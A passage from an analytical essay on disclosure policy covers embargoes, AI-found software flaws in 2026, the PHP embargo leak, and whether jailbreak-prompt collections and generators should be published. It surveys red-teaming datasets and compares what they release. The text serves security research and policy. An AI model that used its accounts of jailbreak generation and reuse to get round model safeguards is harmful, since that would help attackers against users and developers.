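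Arora and colleagues also found that a longer embargo does not always produce a better patch, which weakens Miller's argument for giving vendors more time. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, the planner can shorten the embargo further, though this sometimes leaves users who cannot protect themselves worse off.

Publishing one unpatched flaw at a 90-day deadline may well cause more harm than it prevents. But a policy of doing so can still prevent more harm than it causes, because vendors who expect publication patch hundreds of other flaws sooner. The threat of publication only works on someone who is able to fix the flaw.

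### Why AI research may differ

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers had borrowed their ideas about openness from software security without checking whether they fit. They were responding to the debate over GPT-2, a text generator whose largest versions OpenAI held back for months in 2019 for fear of misuse. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure," a term from software security. Its critics also drew on that field when they objected that secrecy does not work and that defenders need the tools.

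Software flaws are good candidates for disclosure because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it with little effort. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding such flaws themselves. In the release model, w is small and q is fairly high.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key locks that a computer security researcher published in 2003. The flaw let someone with an ordinary key to a building work out the key that opens every door. The researcher saw no simple, fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys, which meant replacing hardware building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Some knowledge also helps attackers more than defenders. For example, the design of a uranium centrifuge helps someone make a bomb but not build a better shelter.

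Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI are harder to fix than software flaws because they exploit habits that people would rather keep. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which nobody can change overnight. Automatic detection may help, but attackers can use a public detector to select the fakes that it misses. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

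They were writing about research in general and about harms to third parties. One company's chatbot has a known maintainer, so their pessimism does not automatically apply to a catalog of its failures. The conditions they list are still relevant: whether a fix exists, how hard it is to distribute, and who could have found the failure without the catalog.

### If anyone can rerun the generator

Withholding a machine-made catalog may protect less than withholding a researcher's single find, because attackers who can run the same generator on the same target can reproduce the catalog with another run. The chemist Fabio Urbina and his colleagues said something similar about their toxic molecules, noting that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. On this view q is already close to 1, so the holder might as well publish and let defenders benefit.

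There is some support for the premise that attackers can find withheld information on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and released their version to show that withholding the original was futile. Herr and colleagues point out that when a search tool is widely available, attackers are more likely to have it too. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game among vendors, users and a hacker, and its abstract concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when searching for new flaws costs the hacker little.

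But besides computer time, an attacker who reruns the generator needs access to it, a copy of the target to test, a judge that can detect failures, and enough skill to make them work together. For the heating controller, 10,000 simulated runs might cost almost nothing once all this exists, but building the simulator could take weeks. The attacker then has to review the reports, or at least use some trial and error, because two-thirds of them are false. Ranking them requires further tests.

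Turning a flaw into a reliable exploit takes still more work. The private group that Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days, and about a tenth of exploits took more than 90. Its members were specialists, and many could reuse parts of earlier exploits. A catalog with working exploits saves a less practiced attacker at least that much time, even if they could have regenerated the list of flaws in an afternoon.

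These costs exclude some attackers and barely slow others. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves, and they warn against judging a release only by its effect on the most capable attackers. Suppose skilled groups could do $1,500 of harm a day with the controller fault and amateurs could do $500. Without publication, the skilled groups have a 90% chance of getting the fault and the amateurs have a 5% chance. If publication raises both chances to 100%, it adds 0.1 × 1,500 = $150 a day of expected harm from the skilled groups and 0.95 × 500 = $475 from the amateurs. About three-quarters of the added harm would come from the amateurs, even though they could do only a quarter of the total possible harm.

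A common form of the regeneration argument is that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this out of q, because if every researcher reasons this way, each can excuse a release that none of them would want as a general rule. They suggest that each researcher ask which decision the whole field should adopt.

Withholding a catalog can be worthwhile even if it delays attackers only briefly, as long as a fix is on the way. If an attacker needs three weeks to regenerate the catalog and develop an attack from it, and the manufacturer can protect most owners in two, most owners will be protected before the attack is ready. If the fix takes a year, a three-week delay offers little protection against a skilled attacker, though the work of regenerating the catalog may still stop an amateur.

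The holder of a catalog can partly measure how repeatable it is by rerunning the generator from scratch and counting the overlap. Suppose two independent runs on the controller each find 90 real failures, with 60 in common. Someone else with the same setup would find about two-thirds of the first list, so q is at least 0.67 for anyone likely to try. The overlap also suggests that the generator can find roughly 90 × 90 / 60 = 135 failures in total. Fixing the first 90 would remove most of them, which is a good reason to report them quickly and keep the embargo short.

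If the runs share only 9 failures, the estimated total rises to 900. Hiding the first list then keeps most of its entries from an attacker with the same generator, but the attacker still finds 81 others. Fixing everything on the first list removes only a tenth of the estimated total, much like the case Rescorla feared, in which finding flaws hardly reduces the number left. The manufacturer would do better to look for a common cause, such as the way the controller keeps time, than to work through the entries one by one. Both estimates are probably too low, because easy failures tend to turn up in every run, and neither estimate includes failures that only a different generator would find.

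## What happens to disclosure when machines find flaws by the thousand?

In the year to November 2, 2026, Anthropic's Claude models listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, whereas Project Zero's researchers had averaged fewer than 200 reports a year. Coordinated disclosure can still handle any one of these flaws, but it needs one person to check the finding, another to write the patch and many more to install it, and there are far too few people to do this for all of them.

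### Who gets to run the generator

The search is part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding and fixing flaws in widely used software. It began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company did not release to the public because it was so good at finding flaws and writing exploits for them. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In October the company set up three access tiers, which security teams apply for according to their work, and said Glasswing members would move to one of them.

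Anthropic restricted the generator as well as the catalog, so attackers cannot rerun the search without a comparable model. The company did not expect this protection to last. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many other developers would soon have equally capable models.

Two of the early finds show how a new generator can make old estimates of rediscovery unreliable. One flaw had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another, 16 years old, was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anyone who had found either flaw in 2020 could reasonably have expected nobody else to find it for years. Once several groups have similar models, more than one may find the same flaw within weeks, so rediscovery rates measured in 2017 are a poor guide.

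OpenBSD is also where Ozment and Schechter saw flaw reports decline, but reports can decline simply because searchers have already found the flaws their methods can detect.

### Where the queue forms

Anthropic sends some candidates to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. Other findings go straight to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. The table uses Anthropic's November 2 count, which was still the newest on its dashboard on November 21.

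| Step | Findings that got this far | Findings still waiting for this step |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as a candidate | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by a firm (6,376) or sent directly to a maintainer (3,225) | 9,601 | 28,365 |
| Reported to a maintainer, in 680 projects | 5,087 | up to 4,147 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 | 1,452 |
| Patched | 629 | 4,458 |

Three-quarters of the candidates were still waiting for a first review outside Anthropic, the longest queue in the process. The firms had judged 6,009 of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but only 1,862 of those had reached a maintainer, leaving 4,147 confirmed but unreported. Anthropic blames limited capacity for many of these. Others may never need a report, because the firms count a flaw as valid even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

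Maintainers had patched 12% of what they received. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without publishing a notice and Anthropic then has to spot the fix itself. Still, the gap between candidates and patches is growing. Around the start of September, the dashboard showed 26,153 candidates and 421 patches. Two months later it showed 11,813 more candidates and 208 more patches, or about 57 new candidates for each new patch.

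People fix flaws much faster when they own the code they are searching. By May, companies using a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Open-source maintainers had by May patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

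The 680 projects received an average of about 7.5 reports each, and in May a serious flaw took an average of two weeks to patch. At that rate, a project that handled its reports one at a time would need roughly 15 weeks, or 105 days. That is longer than the usual 90-day embargo and more than twice the 45-day maximum that Anthropic plans to adopt from January 2027. Larger projects can work on several patches at once, and minor flaws may take less time. But the reports are probably spread unevenly, so some projects will have far more than seven.

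A disclosure deadline does little to help a volunteer maintainer who already has more flaws to fix than she can handle. Publishing the details of her sixth unpatched flaw on day 90 may change the order in which she fixes them, but it won't bring in anyone to help her, and it tells attackers about a flaw that has no fix.

Both of the large AI programs have therefore tried to give maintainers more finished work. OpenAI started its program in June with the security firm Trail of Bits. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers review the model's findings first and help with the patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in the first week, along with 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects.

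By November, OpenAI had automated more of this. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run that validated 948 flaws in Linux and generated a patch for each one, for $1.2 million in computing charges, or about $1,270 per flaw. Each flaw let someone with an ordinary account on a machine gain greater control of it. A maintainer still has to spend time deciding whether each patch is safe to ship, though less time than writing it would take. Many criminal groups could also afford such a run if they had the model, and they would need fewer flaws.

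### How to prove that a secret exists

Outsiders cannot check a catalog of thousands of unpublished flaws, so they have to trust whoever holds it. Anthropic partly addresses this with hash commitments, which are published fingerprints of secret documents.

Suppose the researcher who found the heating controller's clock-change fault wants to prove later what she knew. She runs her finished report through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string. The one Anthropic uses, SHA-3-512, always produces 128 characters. She posts the string and keeps the report private. After the patch is out, she publishes the report, and anyone can run it through the same function. If the result matches the string, the report has not changed since she posted it. Moving a comma would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second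 report that produces the same one.

Nobody can run the function backward either, but an attacker can guess. If the report were one short sentence, such as a controller's name followed by "mishandles repeated hours," a program could hash millions of similar sentences and look for a match. A long, detailed report is much harder to guess. The researcher can rule out guessing by adding a long random string to the report before hashing it, then revealing the string along with the report.

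Anthropic's ledger held 7,349 of these hashes on November 2. Until the maintainer hears about a flaw, its entry shows only the hash and a commitment date. Anthropic then adds the status, discovery date and severity ratings, and names the project and the kind of bug only when the disclosure window closes. This gives attackers much less information than Project Zero's early notices do, but it is also less useful to a phone maker that wants to know whether to expect a fix.

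A matching hash does not prove that the researcher found the flaw herself, or even that the flaw is real, since people can hash a mistaken or invented claim. It proves the date only if someone else saw the hash at the time. Anthropic's commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Someone could also post a hundred hashed guesses and reveal only the three that turned out to be right. Anthropic makes this harder by leaving withdrawn entries on the ledger and marking them. But the ledger covers only findings that the company has reported or plans to report, so roughly 30,000 candidates have no hash.

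### Do the published numbers hold up?

Schneier, who had argued for full disclosure because it makes vendors answer to the public, was unimpressed by the May figures. He wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that hardly any of the flaws had a patch and that something about the data seemed "fishy." He called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, though he gave no evidence for this in the post.

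Anthropic's reply to the first complaint is that publishing details would endanger users until patches are widely installed. This is the usual argument for an embargo, and it is a good one for any single flaw. The company also attributed the low number of patches partly to timing, because in May most reports were still well inside the 90-day window. That explanation has weakened, since maintainers had received roughly 2,560 findings by early September and, even if all 629 patches counted in November were for those findings, three-quarters of the findings were still open about two months later.

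The closest outside check came from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the dashboard and the ledger did not match. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger showed 202. The main ledger contained 82 CVE numbers, and the separate CVE list had 70. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it helps customers sort serious flaws from trivial ones, and the article ends by advertising its products. But the counts came from Anthropic's own pages, and Garrity also described AI tools as very valuable for finding flaws.

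Anthropic says its lists leave out identifiers whose disclosure window is still open or which the assigning body has not yet published. This could explain the missing CVE numbers, but it does not obviously explain why 219 patches were missing from the ledger. The company later cut some of its totals because of duplicates, which suggests Garrity was right to suspect the data needed more review.

One of his arguments is weaker. He cited the ledger's having more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202) as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 91% of reviewed findings were real. But those 247 made up only 9% of the ledger, and they outnumbered the fixes mostly because fixes are slow.

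Claude and the maintainers often disagreed about severity. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic says that Claude rates a flaw before hearing from the maintainer and doesn't know each project's own rules. It says the outside firms do consider such context, so their ratings tend to be lower.

The November dashboard hardly shows this. Of the 1,868 findings that the firms had rated, Claude rated 76.6% high or critical and the firms rated 75.5% that way. They differed mainly over the "critical" class, where the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 ratings. In May the firms had been much stricter, placing only 62.4% of the findings that Claude rated high or critical in those two classes. The change is most likely due to selection. The November comparison covers only findings on the ledger, and Anthropic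 prioritizes serious flaws when it decides what to report, so findings that a firm marked down would often be left out.

Maintainers know best how people use their software, though they also have some reason to play down its flaws. If nine in ten reports to an overloaded project are rated high severity, the rating no longer helps anyone choose what to fix first.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If all 18 are among the 202 fixes on the ledger, about one fix in eleven happened without Anthropic's report. These cases are rare direct evidence that other people find flaws waiting in the queue. Defenders found these 18, or at least the flaws reached someone who fixed them, but an attacker's discovery would not have left a patch to count.

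### The PHP embargo

The hardest test of a shared embargo in 2026 came from PHP, a programming language that by some estimates more than 70% of websites use. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of a memory problem in 2024 while repairing something else. The security team considered several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs. The team needed consensus to choose one and could not reach it. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use the problem to take over a server, so work on it stopped and restarted for months.

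On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif showed that, and the fix became the foundation's top priority. PHP's developers were short of people and afraid of shipping the wrong fix, which were better reasons for delay than the vendors in Schneier's account had. But as with those vendors, it took a working demonstration to get the flaw fixed.

OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day. Calif was working within OpenAI's program, and Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reports that it used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two searchers with related tools and the same target will often find the same things, which makes the coincidence less striking. The security company Wiz provides better evidence of rediscovery. It reported further ways to attack the problem on August 24, and OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a statement from October, credits it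 with finding both of the flaws that PHP eventually patched on its own. After two years without progress on the problem, at least two separate parties had found it within 13 days. The timing fits the bunching in the Chrome records, although one famous case cannot establish a rate.

OpenAI turned the two-month response into a proposal for handling critical flaws in widely used software. It has five stages:

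1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw, then build a fix and test it, partly by having AI models look for ways around it.
2. Organizations that protect many others, such as hosting companies, get time to prepare.
3. Governments join the response.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

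Maintainers decide which organizations learn of a flaw before public disclosure, based on how many people each one protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep the flaw secret. Each participant gets only the details its job requires. The group reconsiders the disclosure date if the flaw leaks, if attackers start using it, if a public patch reveals it or if the repair stalls.

Each additional organization that knows about a flaw makes a leak more likely. If each of 50 organizations has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. With 200 organizations it is 87%. The 1% is only an illustration, but information about the PHP bugs did leak, about two days before the planned release. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif published a video of its demonstration by mistake and that copies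 kept circulating after the firm deleted it. Then Chainguard, a distributor that had received the patch in advance, shipped it to its own users early, so attackers could study the fix while other PHP users were still waiting for it. The PHP team released the patches on October 21, a day early and 71 days after Calif's report.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release by citing reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, answered that those reports did not hold up. The question is less settled than that, because Amazon recorded an attempted exploit four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attempt came before the video circulated and Chainguard acted, so neither can have caused it. It may have come from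 another independent finder or an earlier leak. But even real attacks would have justified an earlier date for everyone, as OpenAI's plan provides, rather than a head start for one company's customers.

Even after the release, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline while they worked out what to do. The PHP project no longer updates versions older than 8.2, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch. For the owners of those systems, the embargo only delayed when attackers learned the details.

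Two days after the patches, someone made another serious PHP flaw public (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). Users waited about four weeks for the fix. The November release fixed seven critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix had been incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Miller had warned about second updates of this kind. It is hard to know whether more time would have helped, since the team had been working on the problem for ten weeks, around the clock at the end.

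Meanwhile, ordinary reports kept arriving. Between July 1 and mid-October, the PHP security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a member of the small team reads each report and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict. Anthropic's outside firms rejected only about 6% of what they reviewed, so the many bad reports may be due less to the best models than to people who submit a model's output without checking it.

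### How fast attackers react

In August 2026 the software blogger Willison (2026) drew attention to a case in which probing began about ten minutes after a fix became public. The first-hand account, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026), is by Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who maintains a web library for the programming language OCaml. He opened a public proposal to fix a flaw in the library and expected to have days before anyone probed for it, but within minutes his own web server was receiving requests that matched the flaw.

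Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public code for fixes. He may well be right, but the timing alone does not prove it, because scanners constantly test public web servers for this very common kind of flaw. Ruling out coincidence would require knowing how many similar requests the server had received in the preceding weeks, and whether other servers running the library had the same jump in requests.

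His second observation is stronger because he tested it himself. He gave his own AI agents only a rough idea of the problem, and they found a way to exploit it. As the maintainer, he was better placed than a stranger to tell them where to look, so this is probably close to an attacker's best case. The result still suggests that the "idea" part of a catalog entry, in Bostrom's terms, is now nearly as useful to an attacker as the data, whereas a one-line description used to leave days of skilled work.

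Madhavapeddy argues that embargoes no longer give defenders extra time, but his evidence counts most heavily against discussing a security fix in public before its release. An embargo that keeps the flaw private still denies attackers that hint. Project Zero's 30 days of silence after the patch have lost most of their protective value. If a model can reconstruct the flaw from the patch in half an hour, as The Decoder reported, withholding the write-up does little to slow attackers.

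Attackers use AI for more than reading patches. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes attackers built with AI. One example doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the same attackers could have built the exploit without AI.

The broader figures on attack speed are also hard to interpret. Mandiant's average time from disclosure to exploitation has fallen, but the figures end in 2025, before models like Mythos Preview, so those models cannot explain the fall. Faster reading of patches also cannot explain attacks that begin before a patch exists. Better evidence would come from comparing the number of attacks on flaws whose fixes were developed in public with the number on similar flaws whose fixes were developed in private.

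There is a case for shortening embargoes because attackers are faster, and for lengthening them because maintainers are overloaded. Anthropic has chosen to shorten them. Fox (2026), of the software company Red Hat, argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI should not override a process that depends on people and trust. Which approach is right for a given flaw depends largely on whether the maintainer could fix it sooner if pressed. Thirty days may be generous for a company that patches its own servers, but for a volunteer with seven reports waiting, that deadline mostly means that the details are published before the fix.

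### Flaws with no quick patch

Some machine-made findings concern designs that thousands of products share and no maintainer can repair alone. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results found by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods that cryptographers hope will withstand quantum computers. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

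The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the work grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. A panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the two US standards based on lattices, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel also expected the attack to improve and advised organizations to continue moving to the new methods. NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

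Publication was easier to justify here than the lack of a patch might suggest. Replacing an encryption standard takes years, so w in the release model is very large. But the attack requires a suitable quantum computer, which nobody has yet, so h is close to zero for now and designers have time to respond. The review was also quick for such a technical subject, because a computer had already checked the proofs and the panel could concentrate on what the results meant for systems in use.

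The discoveries in the other case that week, by contrast, were unpublished. They concerned cryptography in use today and led US officials to urge a faster switch to new encryption, though the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat." The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency described these discoveries as separate from Anthropic's papers.

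The officials published the advice and kept the reasons secret. Outsiders therefore can't judge how urgent the matter is, which is Schneier's objection again, and hostile governments learn that there is something to look for. But "cryptography now in use" is a far larger area to search than one small web library, so the hint helps attackers less than Madhavapeddy's did. Organizations can also follow the advice without knowing the flaw, by replacing their older encryption sooner, though this won't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded and may one day be able to read.

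## Should collections of jailbreak prompts be published?

Chatbot researchers were publishing failure catalogs before their field had anything like an embargo or a disclosure deadline. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues counted 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Thirteen, all from August 2023 or later, are designed to get unsafe answers from models that normally refuse. Most of the licenses were permissive, and only two of the 144 datasets had a restrictive custom license. The review covered only data that anyone could download, so it can't show how many teams kept their datasets private.

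### Four things a team can release

Suppose a team tests whether a chatbot will help someone break into a neighbor's heating controller. The chatbot refuses the plain request, so the team rewrites it until the chatbot complies. The team now has a working attack prompt and an answer that, if correct, explains how to break into the controller. If the team wrote a program to do the rewriting, it also has a generator that can try other requests on other chatbots. The team can publish the plain request, the attack prompt, the answer, or the generator without the others.

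A list of plain requests gives an attacker little. Someone who wants to break into a controller already knows what to ask for, and the usual safeguards catch most plain requests. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) tested eight large models on four older public sets of requests, and no model gave harmful answers to more than 8% of any set. Such lists are more useful to testers, because two teams can only compare their results if they asked the same questions.

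FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, published a list of this kind in June 2025. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports that older lists included many requests a model might properly answer, such as requests for medical advice. Others became acceptable after a small change of wording, so an attack that merely reworded them could look like a success. The team asked a public model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for requests with no legitimate use, about weapons and malicious code, and ended up with 179. Many jailbreaks that had looked very effective on older lists did much worse on this one. The team made the list freely available, noting that 179 requests are enough for testing but not for training. Keeping the list secret would have achieved little, since anyone could ask the same model for a similar one.

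An attacker can often reuse a jailbreak prompt by replacing the request inside it, which saves the work of finding a way past the safeguards. A developer can use the same prompt to check whether a new model still fails, or to train the model to refuse.

Someone who reads a published harmful answer no longer needs the chatbot, so fixing the chatbot cannot undo the release. Developers can use such answers to train filters that recognize dangerous output, but other people can use them to train a model that produces more of it.

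A program that generates jailbreak prompts stays useful longer than a published collection, because it may still find new prompts after a developer has blocked every published one. The developer can therefore also use it to test each new version of the model.

### From open transcripts to training data

Anthropic released almost all the material behind *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). It had paid 324 people to try to get harmful answers from its models, and in August 2022 it put 38,961 of the resulting conversations on GitHub, including the models' answers. Each entry had the attacker's rating of how well the attack had worked and an automatic harmfulness score, so a reader could sort the collection by success. The team withheld the model that computed the scores and removed entries that seemed to contain personal details, such as telephone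 numbers.

Ganguli and colleagues knew of no other public collection of attacks on a model that had learned safe behavior from human feedback, a method companies were already using in their products. They released theirs so that other researchers could study successful attacks, automate the search for them and build filters. They also warned that people could use the data to train more harmful models and asked them not to, but anyone could download it.

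Zou and colleagues (2023) published code that generates jailbreak prompts. It worked on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and some of the prompts it produced also worked on commercial chatbots. The team told the affected companies before publication but still released the code, arguing that the technique was simple and that any determined group would have discovered it. This is the regeneration argument applied to the program that makes a catalog.

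By 2024 there was no good way to compare the many attack methods, because each team chose its own test requests and its own way of judging whether an attack had worked. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both published that year, supplied shared requests and judging methods. HarmBench's standard set has 200 harmful requests and JailbreakBench has 100. JailbreakBench also keeps a public archive of working attack prompts so that other teams can check published results. The JailbreakBench paper says that its team considered the ethics of this and expected the benchmark to do more good than harm.

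*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) describes a release intended mainly for defense. The team searched two public archives of real chatbot conversations and found about 16,850 prompts that could get past light safeguards, all written by ordinary users who had not been asked to attack the chatbots. A generator then combined the tricks in those prompts to make new ones. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 prompts with responses. The team paired each harmful prompt with a refusal, so the dataset teaches a model to refuse without including the dangerous answer. Nearly half the prompts are harmless but resemble harmful ones, and the team paired these with helpful answers.

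The team chose to publish because leading developers keep their safety training data private, even when they let people download their models. It acknowledged that its prompts could elicit harmful answers, but thought the benefits of publishing far outweighed the risk it would add to what attackers could already do. The team published the code and planned to put the dataset behind a content warning and terms that limit it to researchers with a good reason to use it.

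### What recent teams keep back

Later teams have made different choices about what to release. Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained a model to talk AI agents into misusing their tools. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, built generators for testing chatbots. *Accelerating Suffix Jailbreak attacks with Prefix-Shared KV-cache* (2026) presents a faster way to run an existing kind of attack. The table compares their release statements with the one from Diao and colleagues.

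| Work | Released or planned for release | Withheld or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Diao and colleagues, October 2025 | Two sets of attack prompts (820 and 6,342) | The method, for which the team urges controlled access |
| Nellessen and Kachman, February 2026 | Code, the trained attacker, and full transcripts for open-weight models | Prompts that worked on commercial services |
| *Accelerating Suffix Jailbreak attacks with Prefix-Shared KV-cache*, March 2026 | Code, for research only, under a usage agreement | Harmful datasets and ready-to-run malicious scripts |
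| Alotaibi and Ahmed, October 2026 | Code, a library of attack strategies, and starting prompts | The attacks found, except to affected companies that ask |
| Wu and colleagues, November 2026 | Code and overall results | Attack records, generated prompts and trained models |

Maple and colleagues would withhold more than any of these teams. They recommend sharing the prompts, automation code and reusable templates only with approved auditors.

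### Is it consistent to publish the program and withhold the prompts?

Withholding the prompts does little to stop anyone who can run the program. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that users can generate their own collections with the released code. The attacking model fits on one consumer graphics card, and the program needed a median of 24 messages to the target for each harmful request. Many of those runs started from prompts that had already worked elsewhere. The team has not released those prompts, so an outsider might need more messages. But in tests without them, the full program still succeeded on nearly every request.

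The policy does stop people who would copy a prompt but would not install a program, and these amateurs did most of the added harm in the earlier controller example. A company may also notice a generator more easily, since it sends a series of harmful requests, while a ready-made prompt might need only one. Nellessen and Kachman doubt that companies can rely on this. An attacker can train against a downloaded model and contact the commercial service only after the attack is ready.

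A team can also make its program harder to reuse by leaving out a part the program needs. Wu and colleagues withheld their trained generator, so someone with only their code would have to gather data and repeat the training. Alotaibi and Ahmed included their strategy library and starting prompts, so a user has little left to build.

Diao and colleagues planned to publish their prompts but restrict access to the method that generated them. This makes sense if developers will soon train on the prompts, because a prompt loses its value once models refuse it, while the method may still produce new ones that work. It makes less sense for models that nobody will update.

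Nellessen and Kachman withheld prompts for commercial services to prevent immediate misuse, but published full transcripts for open-weight models. If publication should depend on whether anyone can fix the problem, there is a stronger case for publishing the commercial prompts, because a company can change its own service but not the copies of a model that people have downloaded. The policy is easier to defend on the grounds that someone with a downloaded model has other ways around its safeguards and gains less from a prompt. But the team also released its trained attacker, which can presumably produce prompts similar to those it withheld.

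Alotaibi and Ahmed did not notify any company before publication, partly because the harmful requests they used came from public benchmarks, which the companies already know. That would justify publishing the requests, but a company can learn which rewritten versions will get past its safeguards only from the withheld prompts. The team now intends to notify companies first if future work uncovers new kinds of attack.

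### Does published data make models safer?

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* reports results for copies of a small open-weight model, Llama 2 7B, trained on different mixtures of data. In the table, lower is better in every column. The first two columns give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded. The third gives the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused because they resembled jailbreaks.

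| Training data | Plain harmful requests | User-written jailbreaks | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| General data with refusals removed | 59.1 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| The same, plus older public safety data | 66.0 | 27.3 | 0.4 |
| The original general data, with its refusals | 20.8 | 49.7 | 1.6 |
| General data without refusals, plus WildJailbreak | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.6 |
| The same, but only WildJailbreak's plain prompts | 1.9 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
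| The same, but only WildJailbreak's harmful prompts | 5.7 | 36.7 | 54.4 |

Training on plain requests alone taught the model to refuse them, but 43.7% of the user-written jailbreaks still worked. Adding the disguised prompts to the training cut that to 14.0%. A developer who had only a public list of plain requests would miss most of this protection, which is an argument for sharing attack prompts as well.

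The harmless prompts mattered about as much. Without them, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked harmful, which would make it tiresome to use. These prompts are less useful to an attacker than the harmful ones, though the disguised ones show the same tricks.

The model trained on the older public data, which included Anthropic's, answered more plain harmful requests than the model trained with no safety data. The team suspects this is because the older datasets were built from pairs of answers with the better one labeled, and the better answer can still be bad. The same data seemed to help against user-written jailbreaks, but the training mixture and the test drew on the same source of jailbreaks, which gave the model an unfair advantage. In this experiment, at least, the refusals released in 2024 were far more useful to defenders than the older collections.

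Training a model to refuse jailbreak prompts from one generator only partly protects it against prompts from others. Diao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 2,000 of their prompts paired with refusals, along with 7,000 ordinary instructions. The success rate of other prompts from their own generator fell from 70.37% to 0.37%. The rate for prompts from a second method fell from 44.55% to 19.35%, and the rate for a third rose slightly, from 2.56% to 3.66%.

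In both experiments, the people who trained the model had also made the data, so they did not need it published. The same was true at Anthropic in 2022, where Ganguli and colleagues had already used attack data to train models with human feedback. Those models became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types of model did not. All three cases support collecting attacks, but they are weaker evidence for publishing them, because the benefit of publication depends on what other developers do with the data.

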